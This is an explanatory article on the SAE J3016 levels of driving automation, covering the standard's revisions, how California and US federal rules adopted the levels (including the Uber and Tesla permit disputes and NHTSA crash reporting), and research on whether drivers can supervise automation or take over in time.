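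A traffic-jam feature that can't always reach a minimal risk condition by itself is Level 3. When the jam clears and traffic speeds up, the feature is about to leave its operational design domain, so it prompts the person in the driving seat to take over. If a sensor fails, the feature may be able to pull over by itself where there is a hard shoulder, but on a bridge without one, the person has to take over. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, used such a bridge to explain the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 in an interview with SAE International's magazine editors.

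If the maker adds backup power and computing, and redesigns the feature so that it can always reach a minimal risk condition without the person, even on the bridge, the feature becomes Level 4. It still works in the same jams, on the same roads and at the same speeds, and most trips will go as before. It isn't Level 5, because it works only in motorway jams. The person changes from a "fallback-ready user", who must respond to a request, into a passenger, who can sleep through it as far as the design is concerned.

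A feature that reached safety by itself in most conditions but not all would remain at Level 3. SAE International rules out calling it a "partial" Level 4.

The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is somewhat blurred, because a minimal risk condition can be a stop in the lane. Some Level 3 cars also stop in their lane, with the hazard lights on, when the person ignores a request to take over. SAE classes that stop as a "failure mitigation strategy", a last resort that does not count towards the feature's level. Someone driving up behind the stationary car on the bridge could not tell which kind of stop it was. The definitions therefore seem to give a maker some room to move a feature to Level 4 by accepting a stop in a live lane as its planned response, though the maker would also have to ensure that the system could perform the stop whenever needed.

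### The revisions of 2016, 2018 and 2021

SAE International published the first revision in September 2016. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an automation researcher at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, argued in a 2018 lecture that the old and new versions looked alike but were really different. In the 2014 version, the main line between Levels 2 and 3 depended on who monitored the surroundings, the driver or the system. From 2016 it depended on whether the system performed the whole dynamic driving task. Monitoring is part of that task, so the new test included the old one and added further requirements.

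Level 4 changed too. In Inagaki's account, a Level 4 system in 2014 asked the driver to take over and kept control if the driver didn't respond. Under the 2016 definition, it handled failures and leaving its domain without asking the user for help. Inagaki argued that a feature that asks first and copes if nobody responds matched neither the new Level 3 nor the new Level 4. The motorway pilot was such a feature, so it was without a level for the second time. The 2021 text puts it at Level 4, where the car may invite the passenger to drive but must not depend on the passenger doing so.

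SAE International's June 2018 revision kept the six levels, but its wording moved further towards classifying features instead of whole vehicles. In the 2016 version, a sentence about crash avoidance referred to "ADS-equipped vehicles", meaning vehicles with an automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5). In the 2018 version, the sentence referred to ADS "features".

In April 2021 SAE published a longer edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which numbers its version ISO/SAE PAS 22736. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that experts from nine countries took part. Wendling said the earlier text contained a fair amount of North American jargon. The new edition called Levels 1 and 2 "driver support". Assembly Magazine's *SAE revises levels of vehicle automation* explains this name as a counterpart to "automated driving" for Levels 3 to 5.

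The committee also had to classify remote help, which Wendling described as one of its thorniest problems. For example, a driverless taxi might be stuck behind a double-parked van and only able to pass by crossing the centre line. If an employee in a control room steers the taxi around the van with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the taxi is Level 3. If the employee sends instructions that the taxi carries out by itself, that is remote assistance, and the taxi is Level 4, though the passengers might not notice any difference.

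### SAE's warnings about its own levels

Makers assign the levels according to their design intent, and SAE describes them as nominal and technical, as explained in the opening section. Under the 2021 text, a Level 5 feature therefore does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it can't handle. A feature that works only within the United States can still be Level 5 if the reason is legal or commercial, such as a foreign ban, rather than a lack of ability.

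SAE International also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7, because they would blur the division of roles that the levels exist to make clear. Wendling told the magazine's editors that "there are no in-betweens" when they asked about the marketing term "Level 2+".

The claim that the levels are not a ranking is only partly right. They don't rank features by merit or sophistication, as the airport shuttles at Level 4 show. But each question in the procedure adds something to the one before, so the numbers do order features by how much they take over from the driver. According to the 2021 text itself, SAE added distinctions that provide "a step-wise progression through the levels". Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that people still refer to the levels as ordinal despite the disclaimer.

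SAE acknowledges that, for simplicity, its scale combines two separate dimensions: the division of roles between person and system, and the conditions in which the system is designed to work, known as its operational design domain. Each step from Level 0 to Level 4 changes somebody's role. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only the conditions, and the person remains a passenger. SAE therefore says that an accurate description of any feature at Levels 1 to 4 must give its operational design domain as well as its level, but few people who use the levels do this.

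These warnings fit poorly with the document's own stated purposes. SAE wants the levels to help answer "questions of scope" in laws and regulations and to be useful across "engineering, law, media, and public discourse".

Using the levels in law is defensible if a law's scope is kept separate from the question of fault. A legislature might, for example, apply an act to features at Level 3 and above and leave the courts to decide who is at fault in a crash. Manufacturers would then have some say in whether the act covered them, because they assign the level of each feature.

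The public purpose has fared worse. SAE first issued its chart of the levels in 2016 and redrew it for consumers in December 2018. SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) explained Level 5 to them as "full vehicle autonomy". The 2021 standard advises against the word "autonomous", because some people use it only for Level 5 and others for any level, and because even the most advanced systems follow their users' commands. ("Self-driving", which NHTSA had put in the names of its top two levels, is on the same list of words to avoid.)

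Wendling said in 2021 that J3016 was an engineering standard "not really aimed at the general public", and that to follow how its definitions fit together "you sort of have to be a geek". The committee had tried to illustrate the levels but could find no correct way to draw object and event detection and response, the part of driving that separates Level 2 from Level 3. As a result, the chart could not show consumers the difference that mattered most to them.

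### The case for a shared vocabulary

Wendling defends J3016 as a convention that "could be other than it is" but that covers the whole field and doesn't contradict itself. She points out that its critics rely on its terms to make their case.

Bryant Walker Smith, an American legal scholar, gave a broader reason for common terms in his 2015 essay "Engineers and Lawyers Should Speak the Same Robot Language". SAE International quotes the essay when it discourages loose use of the word "control". For an engineer, control may mean a loop in which a device measures something and adjusts it. Lawyers give "control" and "actual physical control" other meanings, which may have little to do with such loops. "The driver does not have control" might mean only that the software is steering, but could wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority over the car.

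Smith proposes that speakers describe the goals, inputs, processes and outputs of the system they have in mind, as far as a human designer has fixed them, and say what authority the person or the computer has over the rest. J3016 does something similar on a smaller scale when it replaces "who is in control?" with questions about who steers, who watches and who performs the fallback. An engineer and a lawyer can then agree on what happened in a car even if they disagree about what follows from it.

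There is some evidence that the vocabulary helps. In 2023, Kim and colleagues held a conference workshop with seven volunteers, all experts from universities, public bodies and the car industry, and also reviewed media coverage and owners' manuals. They concluded that specialised terms make communication more efficient, and that carmakers and policymakers use the levels for that purpose. They also found a mismatch between a text written for experts and the much wider audience that now encounters it. The workshop was too small to show how common either effect is, but the contrast between experts and the wider audience agrees with what Wendling said about her own committee's work.

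Specialists still misuse the terms. Kim and colleagues give lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, meaning a feature that helps keep the car in the middle of its lane. J3016 calls that continuous feature lane centring, and uses lane keeping assistance for a brief intervention that it does not count as driving automation. The error shows how easily people misunderstand each other without agreed terms, but also that seven years of published definitions, from 2014 to 2021, had not settled the matter.

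Kim and colleagues favour revising J3016 and doubt that anyone has a clearly better scheme to replace it. They describe one alternative from BASt, the institute whose categories were the basis for most of SAE's levels. In 2021, BASt proposed describing automation to the public in three modes (assisted, automated and autonomous) based on what the user has to do.

Defenders can also point out that a convention can be corrected. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how J3016 changed to reflect and support what people in the field were learning. SAE published that report, so it is not a neutral source, but the revisions of Level 4 and the new terms for remote help back up its account.

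SAE and ISO have been jointly revising the standard since August 2023, according to DIN, the German standards institute. DIN lists the planned document as ISO/SAE CD TS 22736 ("CD" stands for committee draft and "TS" for technical specification). ISO still lists the 2021 edition as the published one, and the British standards body BSI gives that edition's status as "Current, Under Review".

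## How the levels became legal boundaries in the United States, 2016 to 2026

In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation replaced the five levels that its safety agency, NHTSA, had published in 2013 with SAE's six. According to NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), several definitions were in use and the field needed a standard one.

The department then separated Levels 3 to 5, where the system was responsible for monitoring the road, from Levels 0 to 2, where the driver was. SAE's own revision that month divided the levels differently. The department called cars at Levels 3 to 5 "highly automated vehicles" and wrote its guidance mainly for their makers. NHTSA asked makers for a letter about each highly automated system, stating whether the system met the guidance on 15 subjects, such as cybersecurity and fallback.

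The guidance was voluntary. Manufacturers determined the level of their own systems, and if NHTSA disagreed, it would "advise the manufacturer". NHTSA also wrote that it did not intend for states to turn the guidance into legal requirements.

The states had good reason to want their own rules for automated cars. The federal government sets vehicle safety standards, and manufacturers certify that they comply. The states handle licensing, registration, traffic law, insurance and liability. As the 2016 policy acknowledged, no specific federal rule stopped a company from selling a highly automated car if it had a conventional design and met the existing standards. Any requirement to get permission before such a car used public roads would therefore have to come from a state.

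### California's line between Levels 2 and 3

California's legislature passed its autonomous vehicle statute in 2012, before SAE published its levels. The statute defines an autonomous vehicle as one with technology that can drive it without a person's active physical control or monitoring. Driver assistance that needs either falls outside the definition.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules in the *California Code of Regulations*, which first took effect in April 2018, define an autonomous vehicle as one that meets the definition of SAE Level 3, 4 or 5. The rules incorporated J3016 "as may be revised", so the engineering committee that writes J3016 could in principle have moved a legal boundary by revising it. The definitions in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which the state finalised in 2026, refer only to the April 2021 edition.

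A company needs one permit to test a Level 3, 4 or 5 car and another before the public can use it, but it needs neither for a Level 2 car. To get a testing permit in 2016, a company had to show that it could pay for any harm and that it had trained its test drivers. It also had to report collisions and "disengagements", occasions when the technology had to be switched off for safety reasons.

Carrier Atlas, a trucking information site, describes California's approach as more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states that have embraced testing.

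### Uber's test cars, 2016

On 14 December 2016 Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco in Volvos that could drive themselves, with a trained employee at the wheel. Uber had no testing permit. Emails published in Hawkins's *Uber dismissed warnings about its illegal self-driving test for months, emails show* show that the DMV had been urging the company to get one since September. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving work, had replied that the sensors on the cars were just "cool safety technology".

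In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski argued that Uber did not need a permit because the law covered cars that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring them, and Uber's cars needed monitoring at all times. He argued that they therefore worked the same way as cars with Tesla's Autopilot, thousands of which were on the road without a permit. He said he had asked the DMV how Uber's technology was different and had received no answer. Levandowski did not mention SAE levels, but the system he described was Level 2.

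The DMV replied that whether the law applied depended on the technology in the car, regardless of who was sitting in it. In its letter of 14 December, which Quartz's *California's DMV says Uber "must cease" operating its self-driving cars* (2016) printed in full, the DMV also cited Uber's own announcement that the service would help the company improve its technology in real traffic, and concluded that Uber was testing an autonomous vehicle. "We decide what's autonomous," a DMV spokeswoman later told Hawkins. J3016 supports the DMV's position, because under that standard a prototype with a test driver has the same level as the design the company is working towards.

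Two days later Neri and Tigno (2016), writing for the state's attorney general in *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, said they would seek a court order unless Uber withdrew the cars. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber stopped the service on 21 December, according to Kokalitcheva's *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco* (2016). Uber moved the fleet to Arizona. But by March 2017 it was preparing to apply for a California permit, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017).

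The permit cost $150. The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California* reported that the DMV had offered to help Uber through an approval process that could take as little as three days, and 20 other companies already had permits. Uber objected to the reports, which the state made public. Hawkins thought Uber probably wanted to keep its disengagement rate secret, which is a reasonable guess.

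Soon after the launch, one of the cars ran a red light. Uber blamed the driver, but people familiar with the matter told *The New York Times* that the car had been driving itself. Hawkins writes that a permit would have required Uber to report the incident. But the DMV's letter mentions only collisions and disengagements, so if the driver never took over, the state might not have heard about it even with a permit.

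### Tesla's city-streets feature, 2020 to 2022

Four years later Tesla made much the same argument as Uber, this time about a feature called City Streets, and the DMV accepted it. The feature, part of a package that Tesla sold as Full Self-Driving, steered through junctions and along ordinary roads. Tesla was trying it out on a small group of drivers.

In November 2020 Tesla told the DMV that the software could not recognise or respond to several things, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, as Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reported. The main point of a second letter in December, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released*, was that City Streets would still be a Level 2 driver-assistance feature once every customer had it. Tesla said it did not expect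 to make changes that would shift the whole dynamic driving task to the system, and that it would get any required permits before releasing features at Level 3 or above to the public.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was meanwhile promising Level 5 by the end of 2021. California DMV officials asked about this in a call on 9 March. According to their notes, released with the DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021), Tesla engineer CJ Moore said that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2. He said Tesla would reach higher levels only when drivers had to step in no more than once every one or two million miles. J3016 contains no such threshold. Moore was treating the level as a measure of reliability, as the public also tends to do.

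The DMV accepted Level 2 because its own staff found, at a demonstration in November 2020, that the car could not safely complete the whole task of driving by itself. They also consulted researchers at the University of California, Berkeley (TechStory's *California Regulator Revisiting Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Software* quotes the DMV's account). In January 2022, under pressure from a state senator, the department's director wrote that the feature fell outside the rules because it required a human operator, but that the DMV would revisit the question.

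Because City Streets was classed as Level 2, Tesla did not have to report publicly on it. Companies such as Waymo and Cruise sent the state their crashes and disengagements, as the Los Angeles Times' *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets* (2022) pointed out. For 2019 Tesla reported 12.2 miles of autonomous driving and no disengagements, according to Electrek. Goytia's *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (2026) found that it reported no miles in any of the six years since. Yet by March 2021 drivers in the City Streets trial had covered more than 153,000 miles across 37 states, with more of those miles in California than in any other state. Tesla told the DMV that it recorded each failure of the feature and each time a driver switched it off, which is the kind of data that permit holders reported. Moore even called these events disengagements.

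Reclassification would also have required Tesla to disclose every crash its cars had on public roads, including those under manual control (Insurance Journal, 2022). Of the 824 cars in the trial, 71 belonged to people who did not work for Tesla. California counts use by the public as deployment, so Tesla would probably have needed the second, more demanding permit to keep those customers in the trial.

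Steven Shladover, one of the Berkeley researchers, told the Los Angeles Times that his group had given only technical advice and that Tesla had made clear its "design intent" was autonomous driving. Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar, agreed. He argued that Musk's public statements showed Tesla was testing a driverless system and needed the same permits as other companies. Tesla's December letter had already described the system as a finished product that still needed a driver. Both sides were applying J3016's test, the maker's intention, but they disagreed over whether a lawyer's letter or the chief executive's tweets were the right evidence of it.

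The two decisions are hard to reconcile completely. The DMV looked at the equipment and the purpose of the trial in Uber's case, but in Tesla's it gave weight to what the feature could do in a demonstration. That test might have helped Uber, whose cars had also missed other traffic lights. The best distinction is that Uber was openly working towards cars without drivers, while Tesla had told the state in writing that this particular feature would always need a driver.

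### The federal crash-reporting order

Tesla still had some legal obligations at Level 2. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving systems at Levels 2 to 5 (CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021)). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) explains that NHTSA wanted to check that manufacturers were meeting their duty to keep dangerous defects off the road, and that its earlier sources of crash reports had been limited and inconsistent.

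A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* lists crashes that kill someone, send anyone involved to hospital, or involve a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. For Levels 3 to 5, property damage alone can be enough. The 30-second window covers cases in which a system switches itself off just before impact.

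NHTSA relaxed the order in April 2025, with effect from 16 June. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, whereas some reports had been due within one day (Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*). If one company has reported a crash, others involved no longer have to, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Companies also no longer have to report crashes of automated vehicles with less than $1,000 of damage, according to the Automotive Service Association, a trade body for repair shops. The order kept its basic structure and still covers Level 2 systems.

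The totals can't show which kind of system is safer, though news stories often compare them. Suppose a carmaker's customers drive a billion miles with a Level 2 feature on, and the carmaker reports 100 crashes. A company with Level 4 taxis also reports 100, but over 20 million miles. The carmaker then has one report for every 10 million miles and the taxi company has one for every 200,000, which makes the taxis look 50 times worse.

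Now suppose that 90 of the taxi reports are about dented bumpers, which the carmaker would not have to report. Without them, the taxis have one crash for every 2 million miles, and the gap shrinks from 50 times to five. The comparison is still unfair. The taxis may drive mostly in city traffic and the Level 2 cars mostly on motorways. The carmaker may also never hear about some of its customers' crashes, whereas a taxi company monitors its own fleet. And at Level 2 a driver can prevent crashes that the software would have caused, so those cars' figures reflect the driver and the software together.

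The labels in the data have also been unreliable. NHTSA found that companies had reported Level 2 systems as higher-level ones and vice versa, and it has been working with them on corrections. The amended order also sorts crashes by the system that was on at the time, whereas the earlier charts sorted them by the system the car was equipped with.

The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA had announced a proposed rule to make it permanent. California's DMV now requires companies with permits to send it the same reports for crashes in the state, and will apply the order's June 2025 requirements even if NHTSA withdraws the order.

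### What a maker gains from a lower level

In California, a maker that declares its system Level 2 avoids the permits and the published test record, and can let ordinary customers try out software that would otherwise need trained test drivers. The driver also keeps the duty to watch the road. Makers assign the level themselves, and SAE offers no test that could prove them wrong, so they have an obvious incentive to choose the lower one.

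There is a commercial limit to this. A company can't declare Level 2 and also tell buyers that they may read while the car drives, so one that wants to sell that freedom has to accept a higher level and the rules that come with it. (Tesla's marketing did get it into trouble with the DMV, in a separate case about advertising.)

Neither dispute proves that a company picked its level to avoid reporting. Uber's cars did need monitoring, and Tesla's list of things City Streets could not handle fairly describes a feature that should not have been classified as Level 3. But the rules favored companies that claimed Level 2, whether or not they were sincere. As a result, the state received regular reports on software supervised by professional test drivers, and far less information about unfinished software used by customers.

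### California looks past the label

California's new regulations, which the state approved on 28 April 2026, partly close this gap. A car now counts as autonomous if it is "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3, 4 or 5. An earlier draft, the California DMV's *Article 3.7 Express Terms*, covered only capability. To decide whether a car qualifies, the DMV may use any relevant information, such as demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media sources. A test vehicle's classification stays the same even if a person is monitoring it, ready to take over.

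Levandowski's argument would fail under this wording. Tesla's case is less certain. The DMV could treat Musk's public promises as evidence of the company's goal, and Tesla could produce its letters in reply. Tesla could also argue that a goal alone is not enough, because the definition, like the 2012 statute, first requires a car that "is capable of operating" without a person's control or monitoring. Even so, the DMV now has the authority to weigh the maker's account against other evidence, which goes considerably further than NHTSA's 2016 offer to advise companies when it disagreed.

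The regulations also abolish disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV accepts the industry's argument that test drivers often take over for routine reasons or out of caution, so the counts were a poor measure of safety. Companies testing with a driver must instead report each month the takeovers caused by a failure that kept the system from driving reliably. For cars without a driver, they must report the times a vehicle became immobilised. This should produce more useful figures, though the company now has to judge whether a driver took over because of a failure or merely out of caution.

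In other respects a permit has become harder to get. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker must test first with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Robotaxi companies need separate approval from the state's utilities commission, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes the commission's requirements as unchanged. Level 2 features face none of these requirements, so their makers have more to gain from keeping them at Level 2 than they did in 2016, and more depends on how firmly the DMV uses its new powers.

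Congress could still put federal requirements alongside the state's. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390), a proposal when California released its regulations, would set federal safety standards for autonomous vehicles and strengthen NHTSA's authority.

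## Can a person take over in time? Experiments and criticism, 2013 to 2026

California's line between Levels 2 and 3 also separates two jobs for the person in the driver's seat: supervising continuously, and responding to a takeover request after attending to something else. Someone who responds promptly to alarms may still be very bad at watching a car that rarely fails, so evidence about one job doesn't settle much about the other.

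### Supervising without a break

In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving described supervising it as different from driving. One said, "you have to be alert in a different way". Another, who had monitored aircraft systems, was "always looking for it to make a mistake".

That attitude is hard to keep up when mistakes are rare. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars (2018) tested it in three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes two of the experiments in more detail. In those two, 76 people spent half an hour in a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h and seemed to drive itself very reliably, though a safety driver in the back seat was standing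 in for the automation. The car in front then swerved out of the lane and revealed either a rubbish bag or a stationary balloon shaped like a car, about 60 metres and three seconds away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

All 76 drivers had received instructions on what the automation could not do, with examples that included objects in the lane, and 60 had also received classroom training. Reminders kept their eyes on the road, and 30 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Some never touched the wheel. Requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded.

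Almost all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and only people who reported high trust in the automation crashed. They rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their ratings. Describing the drivers who crashed as attentive also needs some qualification, because about 70% of them had paid relatively little visual attention to the road during the previous half hour, although they were looking at the object at the end. People may also be less wary on a test track with one other vehicle than on a motorway. Still, the result casts doubt on any safeguard that checks only eyes or hands, because people crashed with their eyes on the object, about as often with the rule about hands as without it, and most of them had not realised in time that they needed to act.

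Experiments in driving simulators show a milder version of the same result. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that people made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and nearer to a collision, when they supervised the automation than when they drove manually.

Drivers on public roads also do other things while using partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, lent cars to volunteers for a month in two studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes both. The 29 volunteers who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 feature, ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more with the feature on than off. They were distracted more than 30% of the time they used it.

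The other study followed 14 newcomers to Tesla's Autopilot over about 12,000 miles. The car gave 3,858 warnings about attention, around half of them while the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The researchers also watched the drivers and found that they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the alerts as they learned the timing. The fall in escalated warnings would therefore be misleading on its own, because it would look like growing attentiveness. Both studies used small groups in 2017 and 2020 cars, and current systems have better sensors.

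The largest recent collection, in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), has 16,446 clips of real Level 2 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. From these, Wang and Zhou selected 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following traffic, and excluded planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights.

Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of those, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The gap keeps shrinking while braking builds up. Wang and Zhou estimate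 that in about a quarter of the 2,031 cases, the conflict had not resolved within five seconds.

This shows that danger does not end when the driver takes control. It doesn't show that the drivers did badly, because gaps also shrink during ordinary braking and the figures don't include comparable manual driving. The clips come from cars with openpilot, an add-on system that can drive the car or just record the factory system, and its users are probably keener on the technology than most drivers. The dataset contains only takeovers, so it would not include a driver who never noticed the hazard, like the one with the phone in the lorry crash.

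Crash statistics are no more decisive. IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but its insurance records do not show whether the feature was on at the time, so they can't show that it causes crashes either. *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported a survey of opinions, not crash counts, that ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features above mechanical problems as risks.

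### Resuming control on request

For Level 3, researchers usually put people in a simulator, give them something else to do, sound a takeover request and time the response. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 such studies of Level 2 and above, with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the request (or the appearance of a hazard) until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. In that time the driver has to notice the signal, make sense of it, choose what to do, and get hands and feet into position.

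The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and much of that spread comes from how much time people had. The slowest result is from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so nobody needed to hurry. People with more time use it to check their mirrors and adjust their seat. A long takeover time can therefore be a better sign than a short one, which may mean that the driver was in trouble.

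In direct comparisons, holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, and a sound or vibration got people back about 1.4 seconds sooner than a visual signal alone. People were also a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. The averages may therefore be too low for real owners, because most of the studies put the same people through several trials, whereas an owner might go months between urgent requests.

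Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to separate these influences. Its reference case is a Level 3 user looking at a fixed screen when an audible request comes in an urgent situation, with no other traffic to consider. The predicted takeover time is 2.15 seconds. Because the model uses the logarithm of time, its effects multiply. A handheld device multiplies the time by about 1.26, giving 2.71 seconds, and having to allow for other road users multiplies it by about 1.20. With both, the prediction is roughly 3.25 seconds. A Level 2 driver in the reference situation has a predicted time of 1.62 seconds, which fits the idea that a person who is already watching needs less time to understand the situation.

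Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, and people may hurry less when a collision can't hurt them. Most of the research also concerned emergencies, although the most common request to take over may well be routine, such as at the end of a motorway. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control without time pressure, after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. Drivers took longer after reading, and their times varied more. According to Wang and Zhou's summary, the times in that experiment ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

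A driver who has touched the controls and officially taken over may still not drive normally for some time. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, reported on 37 people in a motorway simulator at about 70 mph. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive and, in another, when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. In both cases, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to hold a steady position in the lane, and travelled more than a kilometre in that time. After the first ten seconds or so, steering was steadier when the switch came at a fixed time. Unsteady steering isn't necessarily dangerous, and the drivers had nothing to avoid at those points.

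Drivers who respond quickly may still take over badly. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers with less warning acted sooner but braked or steered more violently, and later studies had similar results. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), a paper on reminders that combine smells and sounds, describes takeover time as informative but incomplete, because a fast reaction can come with a smaller safety margin or a sudden move across the lane.

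The main gap is evidence from paying customers of Level 3 features. Wang and Zhou describe the road and test-track experiments with takeover requests as small and scripted. The European Level 3 trials they list released processed indicators, not records of individual takeovers. Arguments for and against Level 3 therefore still depend largely on simulator studies.

### How far the car travels meanwhile

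The distance a car covers before its driver acts is its speed in metres per second (km/h divided by 3.6) times the takeover time. The fast time below is the average from an experiment in which people braked for a bright red stop sign. The typical time is the overall average from Zhang and colleagues, and the slow time comes from the 60-second countdown.

| Takeover | Time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
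|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.87 s | 15 m | 31 m |
| Typical | 2.72 s | 45 m | 98 m |
| Slow | 19.8 s | 330 m | 715 m |

The driver then has to stop. If hard braking on a dry road slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, stopping takes another 17 metres from 60 km/h and 82 metres from 130 km/h.

In a variant of the lorry crash, the car sounded a takeover request six seconds before it would have reached the lorry. At 130 km/h the lorry is then 217 metres away. Take off the 82 metres for braking, and 135 metres remain, which the car covers in 3.7 seconds. Anyone who starts braking sooner than that stops in time, and anyone slower hits the lorry unless they can steer round it. At 60 km/h the limit is about 5.0 seconds. (A Level 3 feature ought to brake for a lorry it can see, so the sum matters most when a fault prevents it from seeing or braking.)

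The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is well within both limits, but it does not show that six seconds is a safe allowance. If 95 of 100 drivers travelling at 130 km/h took 2.3 seconds and the other five, who were dozing or had a laptop on their knees, took 10.5, the average would be 2.7 seconds and five drivers would hit the lorry. If all 100 took 2.7 seconds, the average would be the same and none would crash.

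The problem is worse when the figures come from an experiment. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reported averages left out people who never reacted. In a six-second test, the five slow drivers would have run out of time before doing anything, so the published average for the first group would be 2.3 seconds, and the group with all the crashes would look faster.

Studies with longer average times also had more variation, so averages give some information about the slowest responses. But the risk of a collision depends on the rare cases. If a fleet of cars issued a million urgent requests in a year, a response so slow that it occurred once in 100,000 requests would still happen about ten times. For this reason Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe time allowance. According to one earlier review they discuss, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver.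 According to another, ten seconds is adequate, which is also the figure in UN rules. Eriksson and Stanton criticised designing for the mean or median driver, and wanted makers and policymakers to allow for differences between drivers and in the same driver from one occasion to the next.

### Sheridan's criticism of Level 3

In a 2018 paper, Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the 1978 levels, and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticized J3016's 2016 definition of Level 3. As they read it, the car asks the person to take over within a certain number of seconds and then switches itself off, whether or not anyone has responded. They asked whether it was realistic to assume that the person could always respond. A person might miss the request, misread the situation, or see what was happening and not know what to do.

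They used the 1978 scale to generate alternative takeover requests. In a request modelled on its level 5, the automation switches off only once it has confirmed that the person is driving, and otherwise tries to bring the car to a safe stop. In a request modelled on level 6, the person can refuse, and the automation then tries to bring the car to a safe stop. If the person says nothing, it switches off when the time runs out. In another version, the automation asks the person to take over at once and switches off almost immediately.

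Inagaki and Sheridan compared these designs by expected utility, which weighs each outcome by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the person takes over, *a* the benefit if they do, *b* the benefit if the car brings itself to a safe stop, and *c* the cost of a car that nobody is controlling. The expected utilities are then:

- car switches off regardless: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- car keeps control until the person drives: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

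The second is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), so its advantage grows as people become less reliable. The version with a right of refusal protects people who know they can't cope but not people who are asleep, so it falls in between, and immediate switch-off is the worst.

The ranking follows almost directly from the assumption that a car stopping itself is better than a car with nobody in control. A more questionable assumption is that *p* is the same in every design except immediate switch-off, where Inagaki and Sheridan take it to be lower. People who know that the car will stop anyway may be less inclined to respond, which would reduce the advantage, although probably not by much if an uncontrolled car is very dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the car can still stop safely, which won't be true after some failures.

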